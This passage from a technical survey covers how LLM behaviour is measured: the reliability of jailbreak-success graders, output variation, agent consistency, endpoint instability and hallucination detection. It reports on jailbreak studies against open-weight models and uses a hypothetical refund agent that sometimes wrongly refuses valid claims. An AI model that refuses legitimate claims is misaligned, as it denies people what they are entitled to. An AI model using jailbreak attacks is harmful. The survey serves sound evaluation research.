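*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment. Its team attacked four open-weight models with five methods, collected human labels for 6,642 outputs, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four published graders. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders were right only a little more than half the time. Combining graders helped little because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. On one model, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, looked the strongest of those compared, but it was the weakest after the team corrected for false alarms.

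The way the team chose its outputs seriously limits what the results show. People labelled only outputs that the first grader had already flagged as harmful, since labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful, which is strong evidence that the first grader raised many false alarms. But the other graders scored "near chance" on a set made up only of harmful outputs and outputs the first grader had wrongly flagged, and they would have scored better if the obvious refusals had been included. The study also can't show how many harmful outputs the first grader missed, because people didn't label the outputs it hadn't flagged.

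*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best one, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It was right 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports figures for it as low as 45% on plain requests to one model.

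The missing refusals explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because most graders still did fairly well on Mu's second set, which has no refusals either. The attacks and target models also differed, so a grader's accuracy in one study is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. JADES might have had an advantage on one of the two sets, because that set comes from the same paper as JADES, but it also came first on the other set.

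A grader can also have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Another of Mu's graders graded 85.5% of the second set correctly, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Even the best false positive rate, 3.9%, would be far too high for the refund agent, because that grader would report a 3.9% failure rate for an agent that never failed.

Graders can err in the opposite direction. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 responses and the same written criteria, and the measured success rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 responses, the grader Llama-3.1-8B found no successes, while the study's reference grader found 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the responses, but a grader that labelled every response a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%, the share that the reference grader counted as refusals.

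The three smallest graders usually labelled harmful answers "evasive". Some attacks ask for the harmful content inside a story or a historical account, and these graders apparently reacted to that framing. Without these three graders, the highest attack success rate was still two to three times the lowest on both sets. People who labelled small samples of the responses counted more successes than the reference grader did (about 28% against 15% on the second set), which suggests that the larger graders may also miss many successful attacks.

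Some of the disagreement comes from random variation in a single grader's verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked graders for repeated verdicts. Counting an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful", where one had been enough before, cut the measured rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to 0. They used only ten requests, so these figures are rough. The stricter rule is not obviously more accurate, because a grader that recognises a real failure 90% of the time, independently on each reading, would flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 makes a grader's verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

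### Checking the grader

The main remedy is to have people label a sample of the outputs, estimate the grader's TPR and FPR from it, and correct the measured rate. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels, which can be large. In one of their examples, with a rather poor grader and a raw score of 30%, about 200 labelled answers give an interval ten points wide, even with unlimited test data. The airline needs a much more precise estimate. If its tester checks 200 acceptable runs by hand, the tester should expect one false alarm at an FPR of 0.5% and two at 1%, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two rates.

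With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI systems that recommend films and products, sometimes including ones that aren't in the catalogue. On the film data, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

When failures are as rare as the refund agent's, a first step that takes less work is for the refunds manager to read the 120 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms. This settles directly whether 70 or 20 of them were wrong payments. The failures the grader missed are still unknown, so the manager also has to read some unflagged runs, or the tester can add transcripts of known wrong payments and count how many the grader catches. Whoever labels the transcripts shouldn't see the grader's verdict first.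 The labelling form in the recommender study displayed it, and the study's authors acknowledge that this pulls people towards agreeing.

Testers should measure a grader's error rates separately for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing so for each attack method as well. Measuring them only once saves money but can make comparisons between systems less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with exam questions whose correct answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw verdicts from two graders put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened that false deficit to 22 points with one grader and 33 with the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically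 significant.

Both graders were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which for Gemma was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine them, ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases rather than searching for the correction with the nicest result.

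Some checks on graders need no human labels. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, along with the grader's exact version and full grading criteria. If a table shows 180 answers marked "evasive" and none marked "complied", readers can see that the evasive ones need checking.

### When no rate is needed

Much red teaming is not meant to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their criticism when its purpose is to prove that a failure exists or to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Kaur adds that a harmful output which a tester can reproduce is evidence that the model is capable of producing it, whereas even a large set of results with no harmful outputs can hardly show that it is incapable. Kaur calculates that if a procedure produces false findings 1% of the time, a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100,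 so a finding from a more error-prone procedure is weaker evidence. But a person can check a single transcript for such errors much more carefully than they could check 10,000.

If the refund agent pays the same forged claim twice, the airline has a vulnerability and can start fixing it without knowing the attack's success rate. But it needs that rate to find out whether the new version of the agent is any better than the old one.

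## Measuring how much outputs vary

The tester has to send the refund agent the same claim many times to find out whether two passengers with that claim would get the same decision, because a failure rate doesn't show this. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) gives a procedure that needs only black-box access.

### Repeating one request

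The tester picks a task and a model, then fixes the wording of the request, the temperature and anything else that might affect the answer. The tester sends the request N times, each time in a new session, then groups answers that mean the same thing and counts the answers in each group. If n of the N answers fall into a group, the estimated probability of that answer is n/N.

How outputs are grouped can greatly affect the measured variation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever, in 20 words. Fifty runs at temperature 0.8 produced 23 different texts, but all of them named *The Dark Side of the Moon*, so there is no variation when the outputs are grouped by album.

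The grouping rule can also change a failure rate. In the paper's other case study, the model had to classify a borrower whose details made "medium risk" the correct answer. With one wording of the question, some answers opened with "High risk" and corrected themselves a few lines later. Those answers are wrong if the first label counts, but the model got 100% right with that wording if the whole answer counts. The right rule depends on how the answer will be used, because a human reader would notice the correction, while software that reads only the first line would act on the wrong label.

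Even the way a request is split into messages has to stay fixed. At temperature 2, the researchers told the model that the user was Nigerian, then asked for the best album in a separate message. The model named five different albums across 50 runs. When they put both in a single message, it named only one album across 300 runs.

### Entropy, distance and loss

Suppose the tester sends the refund agent one valid claim 100 times. The agent pays in 70 runs, offers a voucher in 20 and refuses in 10. Entropy measures how spread out these answers are:

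H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability of answer i. Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer, and 1.16 for the refund agent. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of answers, which is 2.2 for this agent and would be 3 for three equally common answers.

Next the tester rewords the claim, keeping the meaning the same, and sends it another 100 times. Now the agent pays in 50 runs, offers a voucher in 20 and refuses in 30. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the differences:

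D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This comes to ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Distance has no direction. If the rewording had led to 90 payments, 10 vouchers and no refusals, D would also be 0.2, although passengers would be much better off. Where the tester can put a cost Cᵢ on each answer, a severity-weighted loss shows the difference:

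L = Σ pᵢ Cᵢ

If a voucher cost $10 and a wrongful refusal cost $60, the original wording would cost $8 per claim. The rewording that causes more refusals would cost $20 per claim, and the rewording that causes none would cost $1.

The album study shows how far such distributions can move. Garcia-Lorite and Merino used a version of the question that allowed one album and no explanation, and ran it 50 times at each of three temperatures. Then they added a piece of information about the user. These are the results at temperature 0.8:

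| Added information | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *Abbey Road* | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90% | 10% | – |
| User is male | 92% | 8% | 0.02 |
| User is female | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| User is American | 36% | 64% | 0.54 |
| "I don't like Pink Floyd" | 18% | 58% | 0.72 |
| "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" | 0% | 86% | 0.90 |

The baseline entropy was 0.47, equivalent to about 1.4 albums. In 9 of 50 runs, the model recommended a Pink Floyd album to a user who had just said they disliked Pink Floyd. The form of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers asked for the best album without restricting the answer, the model usually gave a list with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* third or fourth.

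Some of these distances could be due to chance. The researchers treated a change of more than 0.06 in an album's probability as real. But if the true probability stayed at 90%, two sets of 50 runs would differ by more than 0.06 about a quarter of the time, so the change for female users at this one temperature is weak evidence. However, the change went in the same direction at all three temperatures. Combined, *The Dark Side of the Moon* rose from 130 of 150 runs to 147, which is hard to attribute to chance.

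Fifty runs are also too few to find rare answers. For the user who disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, at temperature 2, the model named seven albums in 50 runs and 11 in 300. Entropy rose only from 1.74 to 1.85 because the extra albums were so uncommon. Fifty runs are enough to describe what a model usually recommends, but they would probably miss an airline's most expensive mistake if it happened once in 200 claims.

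### Variation between cases and within a case

Results vary within a test battery because some cases are harder than others and because the same case can turn out differently from run to run. Suppose two refund agents each make the wrong decision 10% of the time. One is predictable and always fails on the same tenth of cases, while the other is erratic and has a 10% chance of failing on each case.

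If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, the variance of the results is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both agents. It splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of fₜ between cases + average of fₜ(1 − fₜ) within cases

Here fₜ is the agent's failure rate on case t. All of the predictable agent's variance is between cases, and all of the erratic agent's is within them.

Many agents will fall somewhere in the middle, like a mixed agent that fails half the time on a fifth of cases and never on the rest:

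| Agent | Variance between cases | Variance within cases | Chance of ten correct runs in a row on a random case | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.09 | 0 | 90% | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 0 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.64 |

The last column is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each case they take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the cases. This is the same as 1 minus four times the variance within cases. An agent that always does the same thing on each case scores 1, and an agent that flips a coin every time scores 0. An agent that fails every case every time also scores 1, so the measure says nothing about quality. (Whether an answer that varies is more likely to be wrong is a separate matter.)

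How many runs per case does the tester need? Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, suggests running a small pilot and then using:

runs per case = 4 × variance within cases / variance between cases

With that many runs, four fifths of the variance in the cases' measured averages comes from real differences between the cases and one fifth from chance. The mixed agent needs 4 × 0.05 / 0.04 = 5 runs, and the predictable agent needs only one. The formula would divide by zero for the erratic agent, because no case is really harder than another.

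Żatuchin studies which brands chatbots recommend, and even within that subject the number of runs needed varied widely. One or two were enough to tell 250 different questions apart. For five versions of a single question about gifts, real differences accounted for only 0.27 of the variance after five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the results behind them came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method. The formula is ordinary algebra and doesn't depend on the brand data.

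Żatuchin divides the variance further into parts due to random sampling, wording, the choice of model, and the model's version or date. Repeating one wording a thousand times measures only the sampling part. The tester has to write several versions of each claim to measure the effect of wording, and repeat the test later to measure the effect of date.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and calculating. The second, τ-bench, tests customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. None of the tests involved attacks.

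Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both sets. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their computing use also varied, especially on GAIA.

On the project's dashboard, the five agents with the best overall consistency in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* have outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.77. The top six in its *Consistency on GAIA* have outcome consistency scores between 0.64 and 0.72.

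These scores are somewhat flattering because each task had only five runs. Consider an agent that flips a coin on every task, whose true consistency is 0. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, two are all successes or all failures (score 1), ten split four to one (score 0.36), and twenty split three to two (score 0.04). The average score is 0.2. In general, for K runs:

average measured score = true score + (1 − true score) / K

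With five runs, the tester can undo this by computing (5 × measured score − 1) / 4. The τ-bench range of 0.58 to 0.77 then becomes about 0.48 to 0.71.

The agent with a consistency of 0.58 succeeded in 72% of its τ-bench runs. After the correction, about two thirds of its variance is within tasks, so many of its failures were on tasks that it sometimes completed. An agent that succeeded in only 32% of runs had a higher consistency, 0.69, partly because failing the same task five times counts as consistent.

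To test the effect of rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few tools, which limits the damage from misreading an instruction, while an agent on the open web may start a completely different search.

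A ratio of accuracies can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes two tasks fail and two others succeed, the ratio stays at 1 even though four results changed. Comparing the distribution of results on each task would reveal these changes.

The models seemed to handle technical faults better than rewording. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores for GPT-5.2 of 1.00 with faults and 0.87 with rewording. The accuracy on that page doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 130 runs, so these scores may be approximate. Most other models also scored close to 1 with faults.

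The fault test may have been easier than it sounds. The test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, with errors such as timeouts and overloaded servers. But in Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the tests ran that way, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls still failed after the retries. Near-perfect scores under those conditions don't show that an agent can cope when a fifth of its calls fail. The researchers also say that their faults cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

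### Rounding and fairness audits

Answers vary even at temperature 0 because batching changes the order in which chips add rounded numbers. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result from 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller.

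Such tiny differences matter only when two options are almost tied or a score is close to a cut-off. Scores close to a cut-off are common in fairness audits, which compare how often a model selects people from different groups. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether rounding can change an audit's conclusion. They kept the models, records and cut-offs the same, and varied the numerical precision, chips and serving software. They did not study batch size. The models' decisions concerned income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission.

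Changing only the arithmetic had a small effect. When a language model with 4 billion weights used standard 32-bit arithmetic, all 204,204 of its decisions were the same on three different chips. A faster mode that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another. Only 22 records changed on both, so which people got a different decision depended partly on the chip. Across this model and the simpler statistical models, arithmetic alone changed none of the 228 audit verdicts in the planned tests. In a later analysis that weighted the records to represent the population, one gap between the sexes crossed the researchers' limit of 0.05, rising from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other.

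Changing the whole serving set-up did more. Zhang and Chu also tested Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion weights, in a compressed format called FP8 that stores each number in 8 bits. Companies use such formats because they are cheaper to run. On the employment task, the compressed version classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version, and an audit by sex that the 32-bit version had failed became a pass:

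| Gap between men and women (limit 0.05) | 32-bit version | FP8 version | FP8 version, same number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 0.0567 | 0.0417 | 0.0541 |
| Error rates | 0.0515 | 0.0394 | 0.0481 |

The gap in error rates is the difference in how often the model selects employed people or the difference in how often it selects people who aren't employed, whichever is larger.

The last column shows why a pass doesn't mean the compressed model is fairer. When the researchers made it select exactly as many people as the 32-bit version, the gap in selection rates was over the limit again. The original result was also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 32-bit gap ran from 0.043 to 0.070, which includes the limit. The same was true of every pass or fail that changed at the study's planned cut-offs, so compression did not overturn any clear result. But an auditor who tests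 a 32-bit copy of a model could still reach a different verdict from one who tests the version customers use.

### Identical requests on a shared endpoint

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to find out whether a model can tell from a half-finished solution whether the final answer will be right. They tried to use a model as a grader, but its answers at commercial endpoints were unstable. They had preregistered how stable the grader had to be, and it failed both of the checks that decided whether the project would go ahead, so they never got to their question.

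In the first check, the grader estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, repeated the requests, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they required.

The estimates typically changed by only 0.007. But in 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the grader had no difference in correctness to detect. In a typical group, the two closest estimates differed by about 0.0000000003, and the slightest change could reverse their order. Averaging more answers wouldn't have helped, since none of 500 attempts passed in simulations with up to 748,000 requests. Zhu and Zhang admit that their choice of problems created these near-ties, so the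 0.40 isn't typical of model graders.

In the second check, the grader ranked ten candidates at a time. A day later, the researchers resent 100 of the requests, byte-for-byte identical. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did. Every request had arrived, every answer had the right format, and the information that came with the answers was unchanged.

The 78% figure depends heavily on how strictly one defines a match. The same 100 replays agreed on the top candidate 95% of the time, and 98.6% of pairs of candidates stayed in the same order. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and swapping any two neighbours makes the whole ranking a mismatch. A company that uses only the top candidate can reasonably rely on the 95% figure, provided it chose this measure before seeing the results.

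Zhu and Zhang at first called the mismatches "overnight drift". To check, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days matched 80.0% of the time. They then split the ten sessions into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, and 98% of these splits gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The grader's rankings therefore varied just as much within a day as overnight. Someone who had only compared one day with the next could have wrongly attributed the mismatches to a model update.

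The problem appeared across four providers, with the typical same-day match ranging from 74% to 88%. In a separate test, a model ran on a private server with software designed to give the same answer whatever the batch size. Rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet, but 89.3% with eight other streams of requests running. Heavy traffic can therefore cause this much disagreement, though the experiment doesn't prove that it is the cause at the commercial endpoints.

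A tester can reduce the disagreement by combining several answers into one ranking. In a simulation based on the measured disagreement, two rankings that each combined five answers matched exactly 98% of the time. The tester has to set the number of answers in advance, because a tester who keeps asking until two rankings agree will eventually find agreement.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Sometimes the model itself changes. An undated model name may point to a newer model the next day. A dated name is safer, but Zhu and Zhang cite Anthropic's documentation, which says that the software and hardware around a fixed set of weights can change and slightly alter the model's behaviour. A provider could also substitute a cheaper model, or a compressed copy of the same one, without changing the name.

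Some providers include a "fingerprint" with each answer that is supposed to identify the set-up behind it. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, these fingerprints didn't reliably show whether answers would match. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and answers with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant, yet DeepSeek's rankings matched only 88% of the time. Mistral and Qwen left the field empty.

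Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest saving the first distribution of answers as a baseline, repeating the same requests later, and computing the distance between the old and new distributions. Because two samples always differ a little, the tester needs to know how large a distance chance would produce. One way to estimate this is to pool all the answers, then repeatedly shuffle the dates among them and recompute the distance. If only 1% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

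Żatuchin recommends two other tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits numbers, such as the length of an answer or the size of a refund. For every possible value, the tester computes the share of answers at or below it on each date, and the test uses the largest gap between the two shares. The Population Stability Index suits categories:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old share of answer i and qᵢ is its new share. Suppose the refund agent went from 70 payments, 20 vouchers and 10 refusals in the spring to 50, 20 and 30 in the autumn. The index would be 0.29. Credit analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but that is a rule of thumb, and chance alone can produce such a value when there are few runs.

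All of these methods need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that refusals of a valid claim have risen from 10% to 20%, the tester needs about 200 runs on each date. The runs should also be spread over several sessions, because 200 runs in a single hour could all come from an unusual hour and are therefore less informative than 200 runs over a week. When Zhu and Zhang repeated their replays over five more days, the typical same-day match was 78% on one day and between 80% and 82.5% on the others, and nothing they recorded had indicated in advance that the 78% day would be different.

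If the weights are public, the tester can check directly for substitution by running a copy and comparing its answers with the endpoint's. A difference wouldn't prove that the provider had swapped the model, because compressing a model can also change its answers. The FP8 version of Mistral Small, a compressed copy of the same model, changed 3.4% of the decisions in Zhang and Chu's study. Even if the answers match, the tester learns little about requests it never sent. The airline's tester can't download the refund agent's weights, but repeated runs can show that the agent refuses more valid claims than it did in the spring. The tester has to ask the airline whether the cause is a new model, system prompt or filter.

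## When variation reveals errors and when it does not

Checking answers is usually the most laborious part of a test, because somebody who knows the airline's policy has to read each claim. Repeated runs can reveal some errors without this check. If a claim has only one correct decision and the refund agent gives several different ones, the tester knows that some are wrong, even without knowing which.

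### A floor but no ceiling

Take again the agent that pays a claim in 70 of 100 runs, offers a voucher in 20 and refuses in 10, but suppose the tester doesn't know what the policy requires. If payment is correct, 30 runs were wrong. If refusal is correct, 90 were. If the agent should have passed the case to an employee, which it never did, all 100 were wrong. So at least 30% of the runs were wrong, and in general:

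error rate ≥ 1 − share of the most common answer

Averaging this over all the claims gives a minimum error rate for the whole battery, but there is no matching maximum. If the agent makes the same decision on a claim 100 times, the minimum for that claim is zero, and the true error rate is either 0% or 100%.

Disagreement between two models also reveals errors. If they make different decisions on 12% of claims, at least one of them is wrong on each of those claims, so the worse model is wrong on at least 6% of all claims. Their agreement on the other 88% doesn't by itself show that those decisions are correct.

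A tester can sometimes raise the minimum by asking about both a claim and its opposite. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. A tester without an answer key can be certain of those six shared errors but can't distinguish the other four from agreement on the true claim.

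The paper also proves that a tester can't do better using the answers alone. When both models accept the same claim in a pair and reject the other, the tester sees the same answers whether they accepted the true claim or the false one. So the tester can't rule out that the models are wrong on every pair where they agree.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on four sets of paired claims. On three of the sets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims a typical pair of models accepted were false. Contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false. On the fourth set, which consists of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the accepted claims were false.

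### Semantic entropy

Many questions don't have a short list of possible answers. For these, a tester can use semantic entropy, which is the entropy of a set of answers grouped by meaning.

Suppose the tester asks the airline's agent ten times how long a passenger has to claim a refund. All ten answers are worded differently. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "30 days" and "You have 30 days to claim" belong together. Six answers turn out to mean 30 days, three mean 60 days and one means 14 days. The semantic entropy is:

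−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30

Counting every wording as a separate answer would have given an entropy of 3.32, even if all ten answers had meant 30 days. In that case, the semantic entropy would have been 0. The tester flags questions whose semantic entropy is above a threshold.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the standard account of the method, although three of its four authors had proposed the idea in 2023. The method is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them.

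They tested six open-weight models on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. They used another language model to group answers that meant the same thing.

Each method's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The main version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, but a version that only counts answers did about as well, and it needs only black-box access because it doesn't use those probabilities.

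Longer texts need an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then measured whether GPT-4 gave the same answers again. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 to check them.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method raised a false alarm because it treated these as different answers. It also requires a lot of computation, though *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

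The Nature study states that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Its good results suggested that many of the errors in the models it tested were arbitrary, but they don't show the same for newer models.

### An audit of an on-device model

A user normally sees only one answer. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether one answer is enough to spot an error. They audited the language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. They had only black-box access to the model, which has about 3 billion weights.

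When asked how confident it was in its factual answers, the model gave an average of 98.8 out of 100, and its confidence was no higher when it was right. The researchers collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, such as its length, its readability and how much it hedged. A classifier trained on these features to tell right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of 0.55.

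Pandey and colleagues call this equivalent to chance, but they set the limit for equivalence at 0.60, and the 95% interval (0.525 to 0.571) excludes 0.5, so there was a faint signal, though much too weak to be useful. The grading may also have reduced the measured difference, because an answer had to match the reference exactly apart from minor formatting, and some correct answers may have counted as wrong. The features describe an answer's form, so a user who knew the subject could still notice a mistake.

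Repeated sampling worked much better. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, agreement among them had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on school maths problems. The best signals from a single answer scored 0.555 and 0.680. They then built a filter that withholds an answer when the five samples disagree too much, and chose its threshold on separate questions. These are the results on 103 factual questions, converted from percentages:

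| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers shown | 59 | 5 |
| No answer shown | 0 | 74 |

The share of shown answers that were correct rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. But the model had to generate five times as much text, most questions got no answer, and users lost about 20 correct answers.

The filter looks even better on 76 questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, where the rate of confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But a filter that withheld every answer would have scored perfectly on this set, because the right response to every question was to decline or challenge it. The audit also covers only one model, and the researchers did not record its exact version.

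### Errors that repeat

Five wrong answers got through that filter because the samples agreed well enough. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is about such errors. It defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's temperature-0 answer all have the same wrong meaning. In two families of models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

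Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The score can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the method tends to rate the errors as more reliable.

How many errors repeat depends on the model and the questions. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers on a general-knowledge test. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a much higher share with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four sets of finance questions and changed them in up to ten ways, for example by rewording them, translating them or reordering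 the options, with three variants of each change. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 47% were the same wrong answer in every variant. (With only three variants, it is easier for all the answers to match than with ten runs.)

Consistency was still informative in that study. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. But roughly 90% of all answers were consistent, so they still accounted for most of the errors. Discarding the inconsistent answers would have cut the error rate by only about a third.

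Consistent answers can be wrong far more often on hard questions. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with 48 questions and ten answers to each, the corresponding figure was 36%.

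Some of this agreement was on an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of 48 questions. Varying the order and wording can expose such cases, but many of the finance errors remained after those changes.

Agents also tend to make more errors when their runs vary more. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs of four models, agents got 82–87% of tasks right when their runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard tasks cause both errors and variation. On easy tasks alone, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini and about zero for Claude.

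Training can also make answers uniform without making them right. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions, and on 40% of the questions all ten fell into one group. Entropy is zero on those questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In a direct comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base version and 28.5% with the version further trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences.

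Liu blames preference training, in which a model learns to favour the answers people like. The evidence for preference training specifically comes from a different model, where the rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.0%. Other models had rates as low as 0.5% after training, so the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains the model. The 40% figure also depends on how the answers are grouped, and another method gave 79%. Where answers were uniform, token probabilities still gave a weak signal (an AUROC of 0.603), but a tester needs grey-box access to see them.

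### Different models with the same errors

An obvious remedy is to ask a second model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If they are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of yes/no decisions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

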